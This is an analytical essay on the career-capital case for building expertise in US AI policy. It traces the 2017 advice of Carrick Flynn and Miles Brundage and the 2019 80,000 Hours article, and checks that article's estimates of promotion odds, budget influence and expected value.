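# The career-capital case for building expertise in US AI policy

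## What career capital means, and why early strategists advised preparing first

The career-capital case for building expertise in US AI policy holds that Americans who worry about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence should first gather degrees, contacts, security clearances and government experience, and press for particular policies later. It assumes that the US government will make some of the most important decisions about advanced AI, that nobody can predict far ahead when those decisions will come, and that the people best placed to improve them will be those who already hold the right jobs. The careers charity 80,000 Hours published the best-known version in January 2019, but the reasoning goes back at least to 2017 and to a small circle of researchers, several of them at Oxford.

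80,000 Hours is named for the length of a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The strategy's main funder came to be Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

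### Trading impact now for impact later

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person achieve more in later jobs. 80,000 Hours' topic page *Career capital* lists much the same things, and its *Our new series on building skills* (2024) also includes character.

Building career capital usually means doing less good in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graduate could join an advocacy group at once and do one unit of good a year. Or she could spend six years on a law degree and junior jobs in Congress, achieving little for her cause, and then hold a post in which she does three units a year. The two paths are level after nine years, and after twenty the second is ahead by 42 units to 20. But if the decisions she cares about are all over within seven years, the second path yields only 3 units, against 7 for the first. Any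 real version of the choice also depends on how long the preparation lasts, how much more the later job achieves, and when the important decisions fall.

On the second of these, 80,000 Hours holds that a few jobs achieve far more than the typical one, and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them. Someone who neglects it may therefore give up a great deal later for a small gain now. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Career capital* adds that starting young helps because the capital's value is roughly proportional to the working years a person has left. That holds only if a year late in a career counts for about as much as an early one, which someone who expects the decisive period soon cannot assume. In 2024, 80,000 Hours remarked that the choice to do a machine-learning PhD hardly depends on one's AI timelines (forecasts of when AI of a stated capability will exist).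 That remark is therefore hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, at least for short timelines.

According to the wiki entry, 80,000 Hours at first advised people unsure of their direction to build flexible capital, which is useful across many sorts of job, but later moved away from that advice. Capital for a government career is fairly specialised. A security clearance, which gives access to classified information after a background investigation, is very useful in government and among its contractors but of very little use elsewhere. The forum essay *Should young EAs really focus on career capital* warns against treating career capital as a catch-all answer. Capital is any resource for pursuing a career goal, so people must know their goal before they can tell whether a given credential counts. That was difficult for people following the early advice on AI policy, who were preparing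 for policies that nobody had yet chosen. The natural answer is that a government post with real authority is useful for almost any policy, but how far that is true depends on who makes policy in Washington.

### Who makes US policy

Political appointees lead each department and agency. The president, the vice president or an agency head chooses them, and they normally leave with the administration. The Senior Executive Service (SES), the top layer of the federal career civil service, is just below them. Its members run offices and programmes from one administration to the next, and by law at most a tenth of SES posts across the government can go to political appointees. Appointees generally set the direction, and career executives know which rule, budget line or contract can carry it out. The White House also has its own small staffs, two of which matter particularly for AI: the National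 Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Congress has two kinds of staff. Personal staff work for one senator or representative, and each usually covers many subjects. Committee staff work for a committee's leaders and cover a narrower field, drafting bills and preparing hearings. An expert on one technology therefore tends to be more useful on a committee than in a member's office.

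Think tanks have no formal power, but their researchers write proposals and testimony that officials may take up. Think tanks also give former officials a salary and a platform while the other party holds the White House. When the presidency changes hands, appointees leave for think tanks, universities, law firms and companies, and people from those places replace them. Careers in AI policy have followed this pattern from the start. In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Miles Brundage (2024) lists the US Department of Energy, two universities, the AI company OpenAI and affiliations with various think tanks in his own background.

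In a system with so much movement, who knows and trusts a candidate can matter as much as what the candidate knows. The forum essay *The career and the community* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Its director, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how US politics works, and the essay suggests that these advantages were just as important as their skills. If that is right, people can't wait until the month of a decision to acquire the means to influence it.

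### Flynn's argument for preparing and waiting

Carrick Flynn gave the fullest early explanation of why a person who had got into such a post should hold back from proposing policy. He had been the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. On 27 September 2017 he published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, presenting his views as a personal best guess and not the institute's position.

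Flynn used "AI strategy" to mean the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, and he thought its main questions were too entangled for ordinary methods. These questions include whether one actor or many will end up with the most advanced systems, what starts or calms an arms race, and how open AI research should be. The answers depend on one another and on how the technology develops. Flynn's endnotes include an example from Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did in the industrial revolution, or it might jump from present-day systems to ones more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel wanted a good taxonomy of such scenarios so that strategists could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C, which the field could not yet do.

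Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for sorting such questions into pieces that other researchers can work on. By his own account, he had tried it and failed, and he had watched people he considered much cleverer struggle with it. The only predictor of talent for it that he knew of was past success. More recruits alone would therefore not clear the bottleneck.

Flynn listed questions on which he saw no good recommendation to make, such as whether to tighten or loosen intellectual-property law for machine learning, create a national AI laboratory, or impose strict liability for AI accidents. Acting anyway is risky because early choices on such questions quickly narrow later ones. He wrote that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of a recent one, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. He also did not trust the usual rules of thumb here, because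 he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible cases that openness and antitrust law might be bad in this field, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good.

Flynn thought a few recommendations were safe whatever the research found. Governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that they fund joint research projects in relatively neutral countries. One reviewer thought it debatable whether the list should be so short. Brundage, whose comment Flynn also printed, said there were many imaginable ways to avoid an arms race and nobody knew which was best. A large new international project might leak information and politicise the subject. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that open themselves to inspection, though this would also have drawbacks.

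Flynn thought the large majority of people, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for the time being. The exceptions were people with the rare research talent, certain specialists (in Chinese politics, say, or with high-level experience of defence), and the managers and administrators whom the few existing institutes badly needed. He advised everyone else to go to graduate school, take internships, keep close to the effective altruism community and try to reach positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, even where the odds of getting one were low. He compared them to framers, who "need the foundation finished before they can start", and expected them to mobilise once research had produced a direction.

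Flynn warned that, depending on how slowly the research went and how fast AI developed, there might be only "a very narrow window of time" for a massive and sophisticated mobilisation. He advised preparing early because only people already in place could use such a window. But the same reasoning implies that the window might never open, because AI may mature before the strategists have their answer. He did not discuss that possibility, which is the worst case for a plan of preparing and waiting.

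His evidence was his experience as a recruiter at one institute. He reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing policy prematurely, though the reviewers of his draft disagreed about how many concrete questions were ready for study and how much answering them would help. Outside the forum, the post appears on the reading list for an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", with no reason given.

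### Brundage's guide

In June 2017, three months before Flynn's post, 80,000 Hours published a longer and more practical document, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). Brundage was a researcher at the same Oxford institute. The charity promoted the guide in the first episode of its podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). The copy now online has later additions, including links to the 2019 article and a notice that the contents are probably out of date.

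Brundage separated short-term AI policy, which covers issues such as driverless cars and algorithmic bias, from long-term policy, which covers the much more advanced systems that might follow. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with long-term issues. He argued that this work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to settle before views and interests had hardened, and nobody could rule out surprisingly sudden advances.

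Still, he argued that research probably had more long-term value than advocacy at that moment, because there were so few good proposals to advocate and putting long-term policy into practice would likely not become especially critical for years. He also thought people could accidentally do more harm than good. Telling officials that machine intelligence confers a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, might make an arms race more likely, and publishing sensational or low-quality work might discredit the whole field.

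Brundage's advice for aspiring practitioners, as opposed to researchers, was close to Flynn's. Nobody knew which office would matter most, so they should build career capital and take openings as they arose, working toward higher and more relevant posts in the executive or legislative branch. He named the White House science office, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's policy office, along with IARPA and DARPA, which fund research for the intelligence agencies and the military. In Congress, he thought an analyst's job on a committee such as Science, Space, and Technology might be particularly useful. He saw state and local jobs mostly as a way to gain experience, except in places like California, whose laws other states may copy. Fellowships could give a recent PhD a first experience of government. He suggested reading about three AI papers a week, enough to talk with researchers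 and tell real news from false, and advised readers to position themselves to enter or leave government during big shifts in power. The pool of talent was so small that a newcomer might rise very quickly.

Brundage was more hopeful than Flynn about what beginners could do immediately. His main recommendation was to "dive in headfirst", and an appendix quotes Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, who thought it reasonable for a self-directed person to test their ability by spending 50 to 500 hours on an open question. Brundage thought short-term policy work was a sensible way to gain experience and credibility, even if the work itself mattered less. Flynn wanted most people to stay out of policy work until the situation was clearer, whereas someone following Brundage's advice could be working on drone rules within a year and learning how an agency functions.

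Brundage and Flynn commented on each other's drafts, and Niel Bowerman, who later wrote the 2019 article, also read the guide before publication. The two documents' agreement on preparing first is therefore evidence of what a small, closely connected group believed in 2017, not two separate findings.

### How long to wait

Flynn's plan was to wait until the overall strategic picture was clear, but he gave no way to tell when it was clear enough. Researchers can always find another unresolved question, so a cautious person could wait indefinitely while still believing they were following the plan.

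A commenter on Flynn's post doubted that the bottleneck would ever be resolved, or that resolving it would make policy goals clear enough. The commenter thought that trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy was rather like trying to foresee every pitfall of an AI system's design, except that people more often get the chance to correct a policy. The commenter added that some policy areas might allow only one to five years for effective action, and that it might be better to start, watch the results and adjust.

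The longest objection came from a forum reader, klevanoff, who argued that the drawbacks of further research might outweigh its benefits, since confidence in most recommendations would stay low whatever strategists did (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). This suggests a rough stopping rule, under which research ends once another year's delay would do more harm than the improved recommendation would do good. Delay does harm because other people act in the meantime. China had published a national AI strategy that summer, and Washington think tanks were hiring. Inaction by AI strategists, klevanoff wrote, "will not mean an absence of policy"; others would make policy with less thought, and would gain the reputation and influence that come from speaking first.

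This uses Flynn's own premise against him. If early choices narrow later ones, a bad law passed by somebody else is as hard to undo as one's own, and Brundage had already argued for urgency because views harden. The lock-in argument favours waiting only if nobody else acts in the meantime. klevanoff added that early mistakes can be useful when they are reversible, but conceded that people can't always tell which ones are. klevanoff also said explicitly that the comment was not a call for immediate action.

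Flynn's post contains a partial defence. The handful of safe recommendations gave people something to propose in the meantime, and he had designed his career advice to be useful in most probable scenarios, presumably including those in which the research stalls. WillPearson, replying to klevanoff, suggested a compromise close to Brundage's view. People could work on policy for the narrow AI of the day, above all its effect on jobs, build a reputation there, and stay in touch with the strategists until they had something to recommend. Another reader questioned the value of theorising from outside, and guessed that ten clever effective altruists drawing up hypotheses about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, people learn it by working inside them, and years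 in a junior government post become part of the research.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell directed a related complaint at regulators in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The paper grants that evidence is irreplaceable in policymaking but argues that too high a standard of evidence for regulatory action can lead to the systematic neglect of certain risks. Flynn had asked for strategic clarity rather than evidence of harm, but both demands can make delay look prudent.

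Hardly anyone in the thread disputed the advice to get into government. klevanoff wanted strategists to "claim a seat at the table" and cited Flynn's call for career capital with approval. Commenters disagreed about what people should do once in government, and how soon. Three years later, another reader asked Flynn how far the disentangling had come and whether more work was now available, but the thread contains no answer.

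## The January 2019 argument and its numbers

In January 2019 Niel Bowerman, hired by 80,000 Hours as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers, expanded the advice to get into government into a long article with estimates. Its original title began *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. The page now online, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), is a revision, which the topic archive, 80,000 Hours' *Long-term AI policy*, dates to July 2023. Two parts of the original survive elsewhere. 80,000 Hours posted the opening, summary and table of contents on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted a passage on who was working on AI. The detailed estimates appear only in the revision, but the forum summary already mentioned room for hundreds of people, and a footnote in the revision shows that one budget figure, $1.2 trillion,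 dates from the first version.

The article is still used as an introduction to the subject. *US AI policy careers*, a reading guide from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, lists it under its original title, though since September 2025 a note on the guide has recommended a newer alternative.

### The premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The US government will probably be a key actor in how people develop and use advanced AI.
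2. An individual has a good enough chance of reaching an influential government post to make the attempt worthwhile on average.
3. Few people in government know about advanced AI and worry about its long-term effects, and the government wants to hire more people with AI expertise.
4. A government career is a good option even if AI policy doesn't work out.
5. Therefore a significant number of Americans should build expertise to work on US AI policy.

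80,000 Hours uses "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable than existing ones, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It expects governments to get involved because they usually do when a technology changes society quickly, and because the US military has kept its lead for half a century largely by having better technology than its rivals. The US government also has powers that no company has, including the power to tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require firms to put government contracts first. The revision puts the federal budget at $6.4 trillion a year, about the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies.

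The government is large and legally powerful enough to matter a great deal if it chooses to get involved, but 80,000 Hours concedes that its eventual involvement is uncertain and that private companies do most of the work on AI. The charity's main worry is a race to the bottom on safety, in which each developer cuts safety research to get ahead and all of them end up worse off. Both the 2019 summary and the revision say that governments could prevent such a race or help cause one.

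The claim that individuals can influence the government rests mostly on interviews. According to the forum post, 80,000 Hours spoke several times with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several people who had advised the government from universities and non-profits. It also spoke with research scientists at AI companies and in academia, and experts at foundations. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could give an example of doing a lot of good, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or redirecting billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours says it could not vet these stories and takes them only as evidence that such employees feel they sometimes have a large influence.

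That reading is fair, and perhaps still generous. The list of interviewees has no category for people who tried a government career and left without gaining anything from it, whose accounts would be the natural check on the stories. The acknowledgements also include Flynn, Garfinkel, Brundage and Beckstead, who all contributed to the 2017 documents, though according to a note, the article doesn't represent the views of anyone thanked.

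Federal employees told 80,000 Hours in interviews that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things, and that they more often did good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm. This fits well with Flynn's doubts about early policy proposals, and the charity expects the same in AI policy. If the charity is right, an official who can recognise a bad proposal could be useful before anyone has a grand strategy. Flynn thought that even recognising bad proposals was hard in AI, since the usual rules of thumb might fail there.

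Another argument is that elected officials have to be generalists, so they rely on specialists to advise them on what goals to pursue as well as to carry them out. On this view, an expert two levels below a minister or equivalent may influence a decision more than their rank suggests.

The evidence for a shortage of expertise is also informal. 80,000 Hours reports that at every national security and technology conference it attended, speakers complained that the government lacked people who understood AI. In the surviving 2019 passage at Giving Compass, the charity adds that it had not seen much government engagement with the more speculative, long-term risks. These are different shortages, since the charity thinks much of the demand is for machine-learning engineers and other technical specialists, and an agency that badly wants engineers may not want someone whose main concern is catastrophe.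 Such a person can still be hired for the skills the agency does want, but has to spend a good part of the job using them.

The remaining premise, that government is a good default, means that someone who acts on the argument loses less if the other premises are wrong, though it is not strictly necessary for the conclusion. Someone who enters the national security agencies to work on AI might end up reducing the risk of engineered pandemics or of war between great powers, and an influential policy job looks good to later employers. 80,000 Hours notes that how good it looks depends on the job and the audience, since employers often rate an entry-level post at a top consulting firm above an entry-level one in policy.

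### Twenty posts, two hundred people

80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people in government with a background in advanced AI, because it thought at least 20 senior offices would be involved. It supposed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. Dividing 20 by 10% means 200 people should start out.

The division is correct, but neither input is well supported. The 20 is a guess about how many offices will matter, and the charity doesn't explain how it derived the 10%. A true chance of 5% would give 400 people, and 20% would give 100. The estimate is best read as support for "hundreds" over "dozens" or "thousands", which is how the summary uses it.

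The estimate also leaves out how long people stay in senior roles. Suppose that those who reach one hold it for ten years of a forty-year career. If 200 people start at different times, about 20 will be senior at some point, but only about five at any one moment. Keeping 20 posts filled at all times would take 800 entrants. A group who all started in 2019 might fill the 20 posts at once, since they would rise together, but they would all be senior in the same decade, and it would have to be the decade when they were needed.

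A senior role may also be in an office that doesn't deal with AI. 80,000 Hours says in a footnote that very few of the roughly 4,000 political appointments have any bearing on the subject. If half of those who reach senior roles end up in unrelated offices, the required number doubles again. People can aim for the relevant offices, but they would have to guess far in advance which ones those will be.

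80,000 Hours also cautioned that, whatever the ideal number of experts, each additional one adds less than the one before and could have done something else. With enough entrants, the path would no longer be among the best options for the next person, even if it remained valuable. The charity thought the field was still far from that point.

### The chance of reaching the SES

The closest thing to support for the 10% is a separate estimate for the Senior Executive Service (SES). 80,000 Hours estimates that an entrant can expect to spend 6% of their career in the SES. The model behind this estimate, which 80,000 Hours calls very simplistic, assumes that only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the SES.

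In a model of this kind, the average share of a career spent in the SES equals the SES's share of the workforce if all careers are about equally long. The charity's own figures of about 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington give a share of 1.9%, less than a third of the stated figure.

Nor does a different count of executives close the gap. The budget table in the same article puts the SES and political appointees together at 12,000, of whom 4,000 are appointees, which leaves 8,000 for the SES. That is nearer the official count for the period. OPM's *2016 Senior Executive Service Report*, from the federal personnel agency, lists 7,321 career and 737 non-career members, with fewer than 100 on temporary terms. For fiscal 2018 OPM counted 7,095 career members, 90.4% of the total, which implies about 7,850 in all. With 8,000 executives the share is 2.2%. With all 12,000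 executives and appointees it is still only 3.2%. (The service has since shrunk, to 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026).)

The assumption that every SES member works in Washington is also a little too favourable. Partnership for Public Service (2022), a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, reports that nearly 70% of them work in the Washington region. Counting only those members lowers the share to about 1.3%.

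The figures 80,000 Hours printed don't reproduce the 6%. For 7,000 or 8,000 executives to be 6% of the workforce, it would have to number about 117,000 to 133,000. The figure of 370,000 seems to cover the whole metropolitan region, since the Partnership for Public Service places 15% of federal employees there, or some 345,000 of the article's 2.3 million. Perhaps the model used a narrower base, such as the non-seasonal, full-time, permanent staff in Washington, D.C., a smaller group that OPM's *Federal Executive Branch Characteristics* counts separately, but 80,000 Hours doesn't show its working.

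The mistake, if it is one, matters less than it seems to, because the average share of a career spent in the SES understates the chance of promotion to it. If *s* is that share and *f* is the fraction of a career that a promoted person spends in the SES, the chance of promotion is *s* divided by *f*, and *f* is below one because nobody spends a whole career there. 80,000 Hours makes this point in concluding that its average reader has more than a 6% chance. If the average share is instead 2%, and promoted people spend a fifth of their careers in the SES, the chance is 10%, the same as in the 200-person estimate. So 10% is a believable average for a long career in Washington, although the published 6% doesn't support it.

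In an average career, however, promotions come late. The Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service Trends Over 25 Years* says that members of the Service have often worked their way up over decades. In 2022, 13.3% of career members had served for 35 years or more. The same chance of promotion is worth much less to someone who needs the post by a particular date.

80,000 Hours thought its readers would do better than average, especially those with degrees from top law or policy schools. It had no data on this for the SES, only conventional wisdom in Washington and one person's remark that officials joke with Yale Law graduates about one day working for them. As indirect support, it cited its own earlier estimate that Harvard and Yale law graduates had between a 1 in 12 and 1 in 8 chance of being elected to Congress if they tried. It put the chance for congressional staffers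 at perhaps 1 in 40.

The words "if they tried" matter because people run for Congress when they have money, local support and some reason to expect to win. Their success rate therefore overstates the chances of a classmate who has none of these. Elite graduates are over-represented at the top of the government, but some of that reflects the ambition and connections they had before they enrolled, so a reader who took the degree to improve their odds would get only part of the benefit.

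People who understood government careers also told 80,000 Hours that ambitious entrants could reach influential roles substantially faster than usual, but others suggested that promotion generally takes longer in government than in other industries. Both can be true if a few people move straight into influential roles from think tanks or universities while the rest work their way up. In that case, a typical entrant should plan on the slower rate.

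### Budgets divided by heads

To convey how much influence these posts might carry, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at each level. Discretionary spending is the part that Congress sets each year, unlike programmes such as Social Security that run under standing law. 80,000 Hours gives the total as $1.2 trillion in the text and notes in a footnote that it had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022. The per-person amounts in the table match the later total.

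| Group | People | Published amount per person | From $1.2 trillion | From $1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except the Postal Service | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million | $425 million |

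Someone seems to have updated the table for the revision but left the old total in the sentence above it. If the original amounts were calculated from $1.2 trillion, they must have been smaller by a little under a third.

The more serious problem is that each row divides the same money again. A dollar that counts toward a political appointee's $425 million also counts toward the $142 million of an executive below the appointee and the $4.6 million of an analyst below the executive, and they can't all control it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and calls the results more of an upper bound on average influence. It guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff.

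Even without the double-counting, overseeing money is different from deciding where it goes. Congress appropriates funds for stated purposes, existing contracts and salaries absorb much of each year's total, and superiors can overrule whatever choice is left. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much of the money she could redirect and how much better its new use would be. If an executive nominally oversees $142 million, can redirect 1% of it, and finds a use 50% more valuable than the old one, she adds as much value that year as about $700,000 of ordinary spending. That is a large sum for one person, but it is 1/200 of the figure in the table, and both percentages are invented because the table contains no information about the real ones.

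Budgets also don't measure the kind of influence the argument is about. A diplomat who negotiates an agreement between two countries to slow an AI race, or a lawyer who drafts the clause that decides which models need testing, may spend almost nothing. White House staffs are small, yet they coordinate departments with enormous budgets. 80,000 Hours agrees that influence over budgets is probably the wrong way to think about much of what a federal employee can do. The sums therefore support only the modest claim that some officials plausibly matter a great deal, which few people would have doubted.

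The charity also applies this idea to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. It argues that competition for high salaries is fierce because everyone wants more money for themselves, while fewer people have a personal reason to want influence over a government budget. 80,000 Hours therefore expects a person of a given ability to influence more dollars in government than by earning to give. It accepts that government money is less flexible than a donor's but thinks the conclusion still holds. That depends on how much less flexible the money is, which the charity doesn't estimate in the article. People also seek power for its own sake, and the charity describes some routes to a political appointment as extremely competitive in the same article.

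### What has to go right

80,000 Hours then lists what would have to be true for someone on this path to have an outsized effect. She must be in the right place at the right time and have the foresight to take the right action, which requires good judgement and expertise she had to choose years earlier. AI must turn out to have major potential downsides or upsides. The coordination problems around it must be solvable, but not so easily that others would solve them without her. The development or governance of AI must also contain critical junctures, or something similar such as a strong feedback loop.

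Being in the right place is hard because nobody knows which office will make the decision. When a new subject appears, departments and committees dispute who has authority over it, and an expert has to predict the winner or get lucky. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming someone whose opinion officials seek wherever they work. This would help, but a person in that position has already succeeded. Being there at the right time is even harder in a career where promotion is slow. A footnote in the article cites a median expert estimate of 122 years until the full automation of human jobs, so readers could easily have thought they had time to spare.

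80,000 Hours illustrates the condition about coordination by comparing climate talks with the Montreal Protocol. After some three decades of talks on carbon emissions, only a handful of countries had legally binding goals, and global emissions were still rising. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, dramatically reduced emissions of many of the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but industries could replace those gases far more cheaply than the world can give up fossil fuels. Coordination on AI could be easier because few countries or companies may be able to build the most advanced systems, or harder because the benefits of being ahead may be very large. 80,000 Hours concludes that a person contributes most when a problem is just hard enough that her work determines whether it is solved. That range of difficulty is narrow, and nobody can tell beforehand whether AI falls within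 it.

A critical juncture, a term from political science, is a moment when a decision sets a course that is hard to reverse. Ben Garfinkel, the researcher who had commented on Flynn's draft, gave 80,000 Hours several examples of how AI could create one. Tensions over AI might contribute to a war that does irreversible harm to civilisation. There might be only one brief chance to build a better-coordinated international order. AI might allow particular political institutions, including a very durable totalitarianism, to become entrenched when other outcomes were possible. Or the winner of an AI race might gain disproportionate influence over later choices, such as how to begin settling space.

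The article also gives reasons to expect no such moment. AI might spread gradually, or its long-run effects might not depend much on early choices. The industrial revolution gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that lasted a couple of centuries, but that lead is now eroding, so even a change of that size may not have given any country a permanent lead. And if the industrial revolution was a critical juncture, a clever and well-meaning person living through it would probably have struggled to improve its outcome, which 80,000 Hours takes as a warning that people may fail to affect a critical juncture.

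The charity thinks junctures are most plausible if AGI arrives suddenly or unexpectedly. It suggests that people might focus on those scenarios because their work could matter most there, though it cautions that a small field should spread its efforts. This focus is hard to reconcile with the need to be in the right place at the right time, because a strategy of slow promotion is most likely to succeed with plenty of warning, and a sudden arrival gives the least. Both conditions can still be met if enough people are already in post when AGI arrives, which was the reason for wanting a couple of hundred of them.

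### A low median and a high average

80,000 Hours thinks it unlikely that all these conditions will hold, and concludes that the median outcome for someone working on AI policy is little social impact. It recommends the career anyway because of its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is.

These two claims are consistent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the five conditions are independent and each has an even chance of holding. All five then hold in 1 case in 32. If that case is worth 1,000 units of good and every other case is worth nothing, the median outcome is zero and the expected value is about 31 units. A job certain to produce 5 units has a better median but a much lower expected value. Anyone who wants to do the most good on average, and doesn't mind probably failing, should take the gamble.

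The argument is consistent, but its inference from "unlikely but enormous" to "worth doing" is much less secure. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate the probability of any condition or the size of the payoff, and the answer is very sensitive to both. If each condition has a 30% chance instead of 50%, all five hold in about 1 case in 400, and the expected value falls from 31 units to 2.4, which is less than the safe job's. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of a critical juncture is nearer 30% or 50%. But the conditions probably aren't independent, and if they tend to occur together, the odds that all of them hold are higher. For example, an AI powerful enough to do great harm is also more likely to produce critical junctures.

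The example also gives every failure a value of zero, though an official in the right office at the right moment can choose badly and do harm. If half of the people who fail only because they took the wrong action do as much damage as a success would do good, the expected value drops from 31 units to about 16. The charity warns at length about the risk of doing harm but leaves it out of its expected-value argument.

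A related gap concerns the person who would otherwise have had the job. If that person would have made the same decision nine times in ten, nine-tenths of the benefit disappears. 80,000 Hours admits that it doesn't know how much extra concern for AI's long-term effects would improve on the decisions of a typical talented official or appointee. The recommendation depends heavily on this, because the argument treats people who share the charity's worries as scarce, and their scarcity is valuable only if those worries change what they do in office.

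Personal luck averages out over 200 people, since some would surely land in the right place even if most didn't. But the three conditions about AI, coordination and critical junctures are facts about the world, which all 200 share. If each has an even chance of holding, all three hold in one case in eight. In the other seven, the whole group achieves little of what it set out to do, however many of its members are in the SES. Recruiting more people makes it more likely that somebody can use a critical juncture, but has no effect on whether there is one.

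Brundage, by then at OpenAI, responded to the article on the 80,000 Hours podcast a week or two after it was published. He basically agreed that the path could have very high expected utility, but added that "it could also be a disaster and a huge waste of time". He advised people to think hard about timing and about what they were comparatively good at. In the same interview, the philosopher Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, said she generally encouraged people to be risk-neutral in their careers while taking account of their own circumstances. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that the career may not suit people who would lose motivation from knowing that they will probably have little effect.

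### Objections in the article, and its replies

One of the article's objections is that a job at an AI company may be better. 80,000 Hours generally recommends a policy role at a leading AI company, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI, over a similarly senior one in Washington. Its reasons are that the companies matter more to AI development in the immediate term and have fewer senior people, so each one probably has more influence. Company staff also learn more about AI, run less risk of having to work on unimportant problems to advance, and can probably move into government later fairly easily. The charity replies that these are reasons against working in government now, but that government remains an option for later, especially if Washington takes a more active part. It still thinks government roles are likely to be highly impactful.

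This makes the original article's title a little misleading, since the first choice for a reader with both offers was a company. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, disagreed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that, "somewhat self-destructively", he would mostly tell people choosing between OpenAI and the government to pick the government. He thought OpenAI already had reasonable agreement on the big decisions, while the government knew very little about the subject, and that hundreds more informed people there would dramatically improve what groups like his could do. Bowerman agreed that many more people should go into government, and his colleague Michelle Hutchinson pointed out that it also had far more openings.

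The article compares how much a typical senior post influences AI, which favours the smaller organisation, whereas Clark asked what one more worried and well-informed person would change, which favours the place with the fewest such people. Clark's question is the better one for someone choosing a job. He had an interest in his answer, though, as he half admitted, because AI organisations wanted officials who needed less explained to them. Officials who understand AI companies are useful to the public as well, but they may come to see matters as the companies do. The article doesn't consider this danger when it recommends a company job as preparation for government.

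Clark also thought that the article underestimated the value of expertise in specific government fields, especially defence and intelligence. The defence world had underinvested in technology for years and was determined to catch up quickly, and he saw this as an opening for people who would argue for safety and coordination. Bowerman basically agreed, saying that much of US AI policy would be settled in the national security context. In Britain, by contrast, he thought the defence ministry had less power in government.

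Another objection is that a government career involves a lot of work unrelated to AI. Senior decision-makers have to handle many subjects, so anyone hoping to become one will probably spend most of her time on other things, and some of what she learns will be useless if she leaves. 80,000 Hours replies that more of it carries over than one might think, since any policy job teaches people how to draft policy, deal with interested parties and get things done in a large bureaucracy, but it grants that this may be a reason to start at an AI company and move into government later. The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to be a good official, but weaker for someone whose value is supposed to lie in knowing more about AI than her colleagues, because that knowledge goes out of date while she works on other subjects.

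Serving one administration as a political appointee can also hurt a person's chances with the other party. 80,000 Hours advises people to think carefully before declaring their allegiances, and notes that they can remain apolitical civil servants until they are offered one of the most senior posts. But the charity also believes that political appointees are likely to have the most influence over AI policy. Staying neutral therefore keeps more options open but means forgoing the most powerful jobs, where a person's access depends on the next election. The charity's later page *AI policy in the US government* is blunter, listing low job security and high turnover among the drawbacks and warning that many roles are partisan.

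80,000 Hours gives its weakest reply to the objection that government involvement might make matters worse. It accepts that some kinds of involvement could intensify a race to the bottom on safety, and says people should be careful not to make one more likely by accident. It also recommends being honest, keeping confidential information private and remembering that one person's conduct can damage others from the same small community. This advice is sound, but it doesn't help an official work out which actions feed a race. Ben Buchanan, whom the article cites on this point, observed that a commitment not to race is insufficient, because the other side has to believe it, and the history of international security is full of misread intentions.

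Clark's opening in defence shows how difficult this could be. An adviser who persuades the Pentagon to take AI seriously may win more attention for safety but also speed up the spending that alarms a rival. If the second effect is larger, a successful career on this path does harm, and the adviser may have no way of knowing.

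## The routes into Washington and how long each takes

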